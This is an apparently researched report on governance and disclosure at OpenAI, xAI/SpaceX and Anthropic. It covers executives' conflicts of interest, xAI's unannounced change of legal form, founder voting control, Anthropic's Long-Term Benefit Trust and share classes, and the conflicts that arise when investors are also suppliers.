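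Altman still helped negotiate for OpenAI. He testified that the deal came out of mediation after a threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. The board kept the final decision on terms, and others were in the room with him. He called this arrangement a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal."

Altman's role in OpenAI's deal with Reddit may well have been lawful, since Delaware law does not bar a director with a conflict from negotiating. But the process he described is better called board approval than recusal. Recusal prevents a director from influencing the price, while a board that reviews the final terms may not know what a negotiator with no stake in Reddit could have got for OpenAI.

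The public knew about this conflict before the deal. Reddit had filed to sell its shares on the stock market, and Fortune (2024) reported in March that entities affiliated with Altman owned 8.7% of the company. Disclosure rules required Reddit to publish this information, but OpenAI had no duty to do so.

### What the investigations established

Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal from OpenAI. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026). The trial produced sworn testimony and a list of holdings, but no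 finding on whether Altman had abused his position.

On May 8, 2026, James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about whether startups and other companies were using money from nonprofits to inflate valuations. The letter relies on press reports, including those about the $500 million proposal. Comer asked for a briefing from a senior OpenAI lawyer or similar officer on how the audit committee identifies and prevents conflicts. He also asked for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and every current and past conflict policy for directors and officers. The deadline was May 22.

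The request for past policies could be the most revealing part. An outsider could compare the versions to see what the new board "strengthened" after the crisis, which OpenAI has never explained. But documents sent to a congressional committee do not automatically become public.

Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's filings before the company sold shares to the public. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions". The SEC declined to comment. Altman denied Musk's claims in court. Helion told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal and had left its board so that the companies could explore partnerships.

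None of this proves that OpenAI lost money. To show harm in the Helion case, a critic would need evidence that OpenAI accepted worse terms than it could have got from another supplier, or gave up something valuable for power it may never receive. The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it refused to invest $500 million even though its chief executive wanted the deal.

Altman's Helion stake more than doubled in value in about six months, and Helion used the OpenAI contract to help attract investors. But we don't know how much of the increase came from the contract. Thrive may have valued Helion's technology or its agreement with Microsoft more highly. An executive can also profit from a deal that is good for the company.

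### Is it enough to tell the board?

There is a reasonable case for leaving conflicts of interest to the directors, who can refuse a deal and can read confidential terms that would be useful to rivals. If a company had to announce every proposal in which an executive had an interest, it would find bargaining harder and would expose the plans of startups that had not agreed to anything. Many of Altman's hundreds of holdings also have nothing to do with OpenAI.

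The case depends on the directors being well informed and independent, and OpenAI's history gives reasons to doubt both. In 2023, the directors felt they were not well informed, and most of those who acted on the problem then lost their seats. When the Journal raised the subject again in 2026, the board's chair, Taylor, responded that he could see every day why Altman was "uniquely qualified" to lead the company. His response did not explain how the board handled the Helion proposal.

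Altman's colleagues may have conflicts too. According to Comer's letter, Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups that Altman has backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. These ties came out in the Musk case, as did Brockman's stake in OpenAI, worth nearly $30 billion. If Altman recuses himself from a decision about one of his startups and leaves it to Brockman, Brockman may also profit from it. Nothing in the letter suggests that Brockman decided anything about Helion, but an outsider who knows only that Altman recused himself can't rule it out.

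OpenAI could publish a dated register without publishing Altman's whole portfolio. It would need to include only companies that do business with OpenAI, and the court exhibit listed just nine. Each entry could give:

- the interest and its approximate value
- the date when Altman declared it to the board
- what OpenAI agreed with the company, and when
- who made the decision, and which steps Altman stayed out of.

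Such a register would have shown who owned the Startup Fund and when ownership changed. For Helion, it would have shown that Altman raised the idea in late 2022, about three and a half years before he said so in court. For Reddit, it would have shown that he negotiated and the board approved. OpenAI could have protected its bargaining position by delaying an entry until the companies signed a deal or ended their talks.

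Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space in the summer of 2025 and suggested that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. When Business Standard covered his rocket ambitions that December, readers could not have known that his family office had invested in Stoke. The Journal first reported the investment in April 2026. By then, people close to OpenAI said, the talks were no longer active. A register of completed deals would never have included Stoke, so abandoned proposals should appear too.

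A register of shareholdings alone would also omit Merge Labs, a brain-implant company that Altman helped set up, because he owns no equity in it. He sits on its board, and OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing the company. A register of OpenAI's deals would probably have omitted the request to SoftBank, because OpenAI was not a party to the investment in Helion.

A register is only as complete as what executives declare, which was the old board's problem. Publishing the register helps because founders, co-investors and former employees often know who owns what, and they could notice a missing entry that the directors would have no reason to suspect.

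### The draft prospectus

If OpenAI lists its shares, it will have to publish some of this anyway. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) quoted the company's explanation: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not decided when to list.

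Parts of the draft leaked within weeks. 新智元, citing The Information, reported that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, and that OpenAI received $758 million in revenue from related parties, twelve times as much as a year earlier. These figures show little about Altman because the related parties include large investors such as Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI computing power.

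OpenAI had not made the draft public by early December 2026, and it does not have to until it is close to selling shares. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing in September, citing the work needed on "safety and alignment". On December 1, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI now aimed to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors had shown less interest than it expected. Safety may still be the main reason for the delay, but weaker investor demand would be another reason to wait.

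A commentary in Fortune (2026) urged the SEC to make sure investors learn about OpenAI's conflicts of interest before they buy. The finished prospectus should describe OpenAI's recent deals with companies in which Altman has a material interest, which would probably include Helion. It would not have to describe the abandoned talks with Stoke or identify the meetings Altman left.

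## xAI's unannounced change of legal form

In May 2024, Musk's xAI stopped being a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation, without announcing or explaining the change. The change appeared in Nevada company records, which were among the few official sources on xAI's legal structure until its owner, SpaceX, published a prospectus in May 2026. OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential.

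### When xAI gained and lost the status

X.AI Corp. was incorporated on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's business portal. The page lists the founding document only as for-profit articles of incorporation, so it doesn't show whether the articles included a public benefit. The earliest clear evidence that xAI was a benefit corporation is a filing from late November 2023, covered in The Information's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*. xAI therefore held that status for about six months if it began with the filing, or about fourteen if it began when the company was incorporated.

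xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarises a CNBC investigation. At the time, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over its own shift towards profit.

A year later, people were still describing xAI as a benefit corporation. On May 5, 2025, Fortune (2025) listed it as one, alongside Anthropic, in an article about OpenAI's plan to adopt a similar form. The article thus gave readers weighing that plan a competitor as a precedent after the competitor had abandoned the form. In the same month, Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, called xAI "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk". According to CNBC, Toberoff seemed unaware of the change. That is plausible, since he was unlikely to knowingly make a false statement that anyone could check against a public register,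 but someone at xAI must have approved the filing.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that helped organise the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, says it found the change in xAI's corporate filings. LASST also says xAI had told at least one court and the public that it still had its earlier legal status. CNBC first reported the change in August 2025.

xAI may have had an ordinary reason. It was planning to raise at least $1 billion around the time of the November 2023 filing, and investors may have preferred a conventional company. But this is a guess, and neither MediaPost nor LASST reports any explanation from xAI that could confirm it.

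### What xAI no longer had to do

The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that xAI's purpose as a benefit corporation was to have an overall "material positive impact on society and the environment." xAI had to act in the interests of its shareholders, its employees and others it dealt with. According to The Decoder, Nevada law also required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact. These duties ended when xAI gave up its benefit corporation status.

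The public arguably lost little. Only a director or a large shareholder could have taken xAI to court over its purpose, according to *Elon Musk's xAI jumps on the bandwagon of rich startups benefiting humanity*. The purpose was also so broad that it would rarely have ruled out a decision, because xAI could have argued that a new model's benefits outweighed its risks. LASST itself concluded from the episode that the legal form is "not a robust way to ensure safe AI systems."

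The loss of the report matters more, because it was the one document that benefit corporation status would have guaranteed the public. Delaware lets a public benefit corporation keep its statement to stockholders private, whereas Nevada's report was meant for publication. MediaPost reports that xAI never delivered one. If xAI became a benefit corporation only in November 2023, it may have dropped that status before its first report was due, and so broken no rule.

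The report might have covered xAI's data center in Memphis, where it began running dozens of natural gas turbines a month after the change. When CNBC published its story, the pollution controls that xAI and its supplier had promised were not in place. With benefit status, xAI would have had to publish an account of its environmental impact while it was running the turbines, though that status probably wouldn't have stopped it from using them. The timing doesn't show that xAI changed its legal form because of the turbines.

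### Two mergers and a listing

xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on March 28, 2025. SpaceX then acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus dated June 3, the company treats both mergers as deals between businesses under common control. Neither merger gave xAI a controlling owner with different priorities from Musk's.

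SpaceX, a Texas corporation, first published its prospectus on May 20, 2026, 107 days after it bought xAI. That version, SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), left blank the share of the votes that Musk would hold after the offering. SpaceX had filled in the figure by June 3. Readers can compare the two dated versions on the SEC's website. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) set the price at $135 a share on June 11, with trading due to start the next day. At that price, the 555.6 million shares on offer were worth about $75 billion.

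### Musk's votes

SpaceX gave two figures in its June prospectus for Musk's share of the votes after the offering, 82.4% on the cover and 84.4% in the ownership table. The table puts his share before the offering at 85.1%. It counts 350 million Class B shares that Musk could buy within sixty days by exercising options. Without those shares, the table's share counts give 83.5% after the offering, so the options explain less than half of the difference between the two figures.

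About a fifth of all the votes come from shares that Musk has not yet earned. In January and March 2026, the board granted him about 1.3 billion Class B shares, which he can vote now but will keep only if SpaceX meets certain targets:

- For 1 billion of the shares, SpaceX must reach a series of stock market valuations and establish a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants.
- For the other 302 million, which replaced an award from xAI, it must reach a series of valuations and build data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

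Musk would have nearly 80% of the votes even without these shares, so the awards matter more as incentives. They reward him for raising SpaceX's value and building AI infrastructure on an enormous scale, and none of their targets concerns safety.

Class B holders elect five of SpaceX's eight directors. Musk owns about 92% of Class B and has enough of the combined vote to choose the other three as well. Only a majority of Class B can remove him from the board or from his leadership positions, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent. By contrast, OpenAI's board was able to remove Altman, though he returned after a few days.

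### Deals with Musk's companies and a director's firm

SpaceX also had to disclose xAI's dealings with people close to the company. The largest by far is with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm founded and run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director.

| Other party | Connection | Deal | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valor | Gracias runs it | Three leases of computing equipment to xAI | $20.2 billion over the life of the leases |
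| Tesla | Musk is chief executive and owns about 20% | Goods and services for xAI, including large batteries | $1 billion from 2024 to April 2026 |
| Musk Industries | Musk owns it | Property lease to xAI | $3.5 million from 2024 to April 2026 |
| The Boring Company | Musk founded it | Office lease to X | $1.4 million from 2024 to April 2026 |

xAI's subsidiaries paid Valor $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026 alone. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, so the group would probably still owe the money if xAI slowed down its training of new models for safety reasons. Gracias was also due to join the board committee that oversees executives' pay and recommends new directors.

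SpaceX assured investors that its own purchases from Tesla were on terms at least as good as an unrelated company would have offered. It gave no such assurance in its description of xAI's purchases, which were about six times larger. An unfair price could hurt either company. Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX and 20% of Tesla, so he would lose overall if xAI paid Tesla too much, and gain at the expense of Tesla's other shareholders if it paid too little.

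SpaceX and Tesla are also planning joint projects, including a chip factory called Terafab, but they had not settled the financial terms by June. Tesla owns a small stake in SpaceX, worth about $2.6 billion at the offering price.

SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy for such deals when it completed the offering. The audit committee would review each deal, and any member with an interest in it would stay out of the discussion and the vote. As SpaceX describes it, this recusal rule applies only to committee members, so Musk could still propose and negotiate a deal, as Altman did at OpenAI. The policy also came too late for the committee to review the Valor leases before xAI signed them.

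SpaceX has ties to some of xAI's competitors. Donald Harrison, a senior Google executive, sits on SpaceX's board as an independent director, although SpaceX names Google as a key competitor in AI. Axios reported that SpaceX also has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month. These interests could conflict. For example, SpaceX earns money when Anthropic trains larger models, even if those models take customers from xAI.

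SpaceX's prospectus includes xAI's older deals with insiders only if they were still running after the February merger, so a deal that xAI began in 2024 and finished in 2025 need not appear. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported a complaint from SOC Investment Group, which asked why SpaceX had not reported a test for impairment, meaning a large and unexpected fall in the value of an asset. This matters mainly to investors, but if xAI were worth much less than SpaceX's accounts implied, xAI's managers would be under more pressure to release products quickly.

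### Who oversees AI safety

SpaceX's prospectus names two board committees. The audit committee covers the accounts and legal compliance, and the other covers pay and board nominations. The prospectus doesn't list AI safety among either committee's main duties. The full board oversees major risks, but management has "direct responsibility" for assessing and controlling them. Musk therefore makes the final decisions about xAI's models unless the board chooses to intervene, and he can replace the board.

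An investor who reads about the two committees will not learn who can stop xAI from releasing a dangerous model, or whether anyone other than Musk can. The terms OpenAI agreed with California identify a committee that can halt a release. SpaceX may have safety staff or internal reviews that it did not describe, and its board can create more committees. SpaceX also acknowledged that new AI laws in California and New York might impose safety duties on it.

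### How long the change stayed hidden

xAI had changed its legal form by the end of May 2024, but CNBC did not report the change until August 2025, at least 427 days later. The record was public the whole time, but someone had to think to look for it. xAI could have disclosed the change within a day by posting one dated sentence on its website, and it could have given the reason in a second sentence.

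If xAI had been a listed company in 2024, it would probably have had to report the change within four business days, as an amendment to its charter. xAI is now a subsidiary of SpaceX, which is listed, but the reporting rule covers only SpaceX's own charter. If xAI changed its legal form again, SpaceX would generally have to disclose the change only if it was important to SpaceX's investors.

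## Anthropic's owners and trust before and after its stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, five months after SpaceX's. Unlike xAI, Anthropic had written publicly about its governance for years before securities law required it to. Comparing those accounts with its listing filings shows what the company left out when disclosure was voluntary.

### What Anthropic published in 2023

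Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post, explains why the company wanted an unusual structure. A dangerous AI model could harm the general public, which can't bargain with a company the way customers and suppliers can. Becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough, because the directors would still answer only to stockholders.

Anthropic created a trust that owns stock but has no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of these directors was to grow over time and as Anthropic raised money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday business. The trust was meant to ensure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks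 instead of racing to be first to market.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, gives more detail. The company chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for information, but it can withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidential data. The trustees could therefore face the same problem as OpenAI's 2023 board, which felt it knew too little about Altman's interests.

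The lawyers described three ways to change the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it, but only before the trust can elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe". It argued that the trust was an experiment, that few people get such a design right the first time, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. This is a reasonable case for an override, but Anthropic did not say how large the majority had to be, and the trust's independence depends on that number. A few big investors might be able to overrule the trustees if 60% of the votes were enough, but almost nobody could if it took 95%.

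### What outsiders found in the charter

AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The blogger later obtained the company's founding charter from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the charter's two routes for changing the trust's powers. One required 85% of stockholders' votes on general matters. The other required several groups to agree, including holders of half of the Series A preferred stock and three quarters of the other voting preferred stock. Neither route counted non-voting shares, so an investor could own a large part of Anthropic and have no vote on these changes. Anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block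 the 85% route, but the public did not know who held the votes.

On the author's reading, a change also needed approval from 75% of the board, or four directors on a board of five, so two of the trust's directors could block it. This made the trust look safer than it had in the blog. The remaining worry was the trust agreement, the private contract that sets the trustees' rules. Morley and colleagues had written that the company and some large, long-standing stockholders could "enforce" it. Someone outside the company told the author that this is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. The author hadn't verified that, and Anthropic could have settled the matter by publishing the agreement.

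Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026 to prepare for its listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published under a pseudonym, found nothing in the new version that let other stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. The charter also referred to a voting agreement that the trust seemed to have signed, and that might limit its choice of directors. Neither the trust agreement nor the voting agreement was public on October 7.

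They were still private two weeks later, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. It reported that the trust could block important decisions, but in the charter loops found only a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust would have to rely on its directors to stop such an action. Readers could not check whether the trust agreement gave the trustees a veto.

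### Empty seats

Even a well-designed trust can't do much with empty seats. Of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano left in April 2024. When AI Lab Watch wrote about the charter later in 2024, the trust had not replaced either of them or filled an empty board seat. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

By October 2026, Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was the only original trustee left. The other three were Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Critics still questioned the trust's structure when Bernanke joined in July (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*).

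The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic (2026) had announced his appointment as a trustee only in January. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company in those seven months. But a trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even under a rule that trustees must have no financial interest in the company. A waiting period between the two roles would remove that reason.

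The board had a vacancy too. According to loops, the trust's four seats belonged to Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis; and Jay Kreps, who resigned in May 2026. Narasimhan had joined on April 14, so the trust's choices outnumbered the other directors for less than seven weeks. After Kreps left, each side had three directors. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. Although the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, its choices did not make up a majority from Kreps's departure until at least October 7.

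Anthropic announced new trustees and directors with dates and biographies. It is harder to tell from these announcements how long a seat has been empty or why. A dated list of all past and present members would show both.

### What the public knew about the owners

While Anthropic was private, it published no full list of its shareholders. In June 2026, outside estimates put Amazon's stake at a percentage in the mid-to-high teens. SEC staff could read about the owners in the confidential draft prospectus almost five months before the public could.

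News of a plan to give the founders extra votes also came out before Anthropic disclosed it. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the matter, who said the aim was to protect Amodei and the other co-founders from shareholder pressure.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about its mission. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) reviews the company's progress and ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic has promised to publish one every year, which is more than Delaware requires. The main chapters cover AI safety, democracy and prosperity, but none is devoted to who owns Anthropic or how it handles conflicts of interest.

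### Five classes of stock

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. On its cover, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's structure "novel" and describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
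| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Even if every Class A stockholder votes against the founders, the founders win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Selling more Class A stock doesn't change this. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

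*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a majority of the founders must agree on how to vote their Class F share, so four of the seven are enough. If they can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They could keep that pledge without losing control, because the Class F share's votes don't depend on how much other stock they own.

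No Anthropic founder can choose the whole board alone, as Musk can at SpaceX. Amodei needs at least three other founders to vote with him to win a general vote, and the trust elects four of the seven directors whatever the founders want. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds that one of the trust's four seats carries an extra approval requirement. If the trust could not fill that seat with someone it wanted, it would have only three directors on the board of seven.

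### How to overrule the trust

The prospectus and its exhibits let readers study the limits of the trust's power in the company's own legal documents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees presumably take part through their Class E stock, so the founders' 50.1% is not enough on its own.

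In 2023, the danger appeared to be that outside investors would outvote the trustees. By the time of the listing, the biggest outside investors had no general vote, and everyone who could overrule the trust worked at Anthropic or had founded it. Whether this is better for safety depends on what the disagreement is about. Employees who had joined because of the company's mission might stop a weak trust from approving something reckless. But nearly all of them would probably also own stock or options, which could lose value if the trust insisted on a long delay. Under Anthropic's charter, an alliance like the one that restored Altman at OpenAI could legally prevail, but only through a formal vote.

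Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a competitor loses their Class E stock. This keeps rivals' staff from voting on Anthropic's affairs. It also means people who leave for another lab because they think Anthropic has become careless can't vote on the trust's future.

The trust also faces smaller limits. According to Zinner, the trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on that committee. A Nasdaq company would normally have only independent directors there, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's hold on the board makes it a "controlled company". The trust's power therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee. Advance notice gives the founders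 time to object to an appointment, but not a veto.

The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They influence decisions, such as whether to release a model, by giving advice and by choosing or replacing directors.

Anthropic explained the design in its prospectus by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that parts of the design preserve flexibility in case circumstances change. It declined to comment to Reuters. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic while enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership in October fits that view, with a global health executive, a security expert, an economist and a physicist. In 2023, Anthropic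 had listed AI safety expertise as one of the trustees' qualifications, and Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research group, had brought that expertise to the trust.

### Amazon's stake in numbers

Anthropic gave final figures for its largest outside investors in the version of its prospectus issued when it set its share price at $83. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reported that Amazon would own 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the company, which implies about 13.3 billion shares in total.

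Amazon also holds notes, a form of debt, that it can convert into stock. Converting all of them would give Amazon about 1.54 billion more shares, for a total of 3.48 billion. It would also raise Anthropic's total to about 14.8 billion shares, so Amazon's stake would be 23.6%, based on the exact share counts in the prospectus. Leaving the new shares out of Anthropic's total would incorrectly give 26%.

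For now, Amazon can't convert all its notes, because they convert only while its stake stays at or below 12%, a cap Amazon chose not to waive for the listing. Since 14.6% is already above 12%, the cap presumably uses a wider count of shares, such as one that includes stock Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon's stake could therefore be correctly described as 12%, 14.6% or 23.6%, depending on the definition. A company that publishes one of these percentages should say which shares it counted.

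The June estimates were quite accurate. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would have been about 16% of Anthropic without the roughly 1.3 billion new shares the company sold in November. But a range like "mid-to-high teens" covers a lot of money, because each percentage point of Anthropic was worth about $11 billion at $83 a share.

Whichever figure one uses, Amazon has no ordinary vote, because all its stock is Class N. Converting the notes would increase its share of the profits without affecting the election of directors. If Amazon sold stock to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally become voting Class A stock, but Class A would still have only 49.9% of the vote. Google's 13.4% is also Class N, so any influence the two companies have is more likely to come from their contracts.

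### Investors that are also suppliers and rivals

In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It described the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate." Broadcom, which leases computing equipment to Anthropic, also became a shareholder in November.

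| Company | Stake | What it sells or lends to Anthropic | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | Computing worth at least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Resells Claude; makes the Nova models |
| Google | 13.4% | Computing worth at least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Resells Claude; makes the Gemini models |
| Microsoft | Bought stock in the November private sale | Computing | Resells Claude; sells competing AI |
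| Broadcom | Bought about $1 billion of stock | Equipment leases and up to $42 billion in loans | None named |

Anthropic has to pay Amazon and Google minimum amounts even if it uses less computing than it ordered. If it paused the training of a model for safety reasons, it would lose revenue and still owe the two companies at least $231 billion over the life of the contracts. The contracts therefore make caution more expensive for Anthropic, although they don't forbid it.

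In November, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, enough to cover its near-term payments even if a safety delay hurt its income. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 30, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. But its total commitments were about $900 billion, spread over many years, and the cash from the listing covers only a small part of that.

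Cloud companies also control much of Anthropic's access to customers. Lichtenberg reports that 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee and can see Anthropic's prices. They may give their own computing needs priority over Anthropic's, or learn things that help them compete. Their interests in a dispute about safety are hard to predict. Google, for example, gains as a shareholder and supplier when Anthropic sells more, but as the maker of Gemini, it might gain if Anthropic delayed a release.

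Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. But Zinner points out that a supplier may have contractual rights without having used them to put pressure on Anthropic. The prospectus supports both statements, because it documents the conflict but contains no evidence of how the suppliers have acted on it.

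Some of the money raised in November had already been promised. Google paid about $10 billion for stock, which reduced the further financing it had promised from $20 billion to $10 billion. The chip maker AMD also invested early half of the $5 billion it had agreed to invest. Adding these purchases to the earlier promises would count $12.5 billion twice.

### What the exhibits contain and what Anthropic blacked out

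Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its October filing, including the founders' agreement and the trust agreement that outsiders had been requesting. Rijo also found the exhibits useful for understanding the financing. Broadcom can lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover the rent on Broadcom's equipment. The loans carry 9% interest, or 13% during a breach, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at the lower rate, it would owe nearly $4 billion more after a year.

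Two other exhibits give Dario Amodei the permanent right to vote shares that belong to two charities. Under the SEC's definition, he is a beneficial owner of those shares even though the charities get the profit. A table of economic stakes would not show his voting power over them, which is a good reason to publish voting rights and economic stakes separately.

Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. The missing items include:

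- the price of each group of chips
- the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding
- the amounts of computing capacity linked to Amazon's money
- several of the prices at which debt converts into stock.

The SEC allows a company to withhold such details if it treats them as private or confidential and they are not material, meaning that a reasonable investor would not consider them important. Hiding prices from competitors is understandable, but withholding revenue targets is harder to justify. Suppose Anthropic delayed a model for three months to make it safer. The delay might not affect Google's money if Anthropic was far above its target, but could cost Anthropic billions of dollars if it was only just above. An investor may be content to know that a target exists, but someone judging whether Anthropic can afford to keep a safety promise needs to know how close the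 company is to missing it.

Anthropic could have helped such a reader without revealing the number, for example by saying whether a delay of a given length would put any of its funding at risk.

### The rules behind the prospectus

Most of the requirements come from Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must put in their filings. A company must name each beneficial owner of more than 5% of any class of its *voting* stock, and show what its directors and executives own. The SEC's rule requiring large holders to file their own reports also leaves out non-voting classes. New York's law for AI developers sets its own disclosure threshold.

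These definitions fit Anthropic badly because Amazon and Google, the largest outside investors named in coverage of its prospectus, hold only non-voting stock. On a strict reading, neither would have to appear in the table of 5% holders or file its own report if it bought more stock. The rule on related-party transactions uses the same definition of a large holder, so a supplier with a large non-voting stake may not count as a related party unless it has another connection to the company.

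Anthropic disclosed the stakes and the contracts anyway. It could hardly have left them out, because a company selling shares must also tell buyers about its main risks and file its most important contracts. But those duties depend on what is material to investors, so the company has more discretion than it would under a fixed threshold. A rule for AI labs could close the gap by covering anyone with more than 5% of either the votes or the profits.

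Under Nasdaq's rules, a director generally does not count as independent if they worked for the company in the past three years, received more than $120,000 a year from it for anything other than board service, or help run a business that has large dealings with it. As in Delaware law, owning a lot of stock does not by itself disqualify a director. Boards normally need a majority of independent directors. A controlled company is exempt from this and from the requirement for independent committees on pay and nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

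### What Anthropic must report from now on

After listing, a company has to keep this information current. These are the SEC's standard deadlines.

| Report | What it adds about owners, directors and conflicts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Risks, accounts and major contracts | 90 days after the year ends, later 60 |
| Yearly governance disclosures, usually in the proxy statement for the shareholders' meeting | Large holders, related-party deals and independent directors | 120 days after the year ends |
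| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | Accounts and important changes in the risks | 45 days after each of the first three quarters, later 40 |
| Current report (Form 8-K) | A director's departure, a charter amendment, a change of control or a major new contract | Usually four business days |
| Insiders' trades (Form 4) | Share dealings by directors and senior executives | Two business days |

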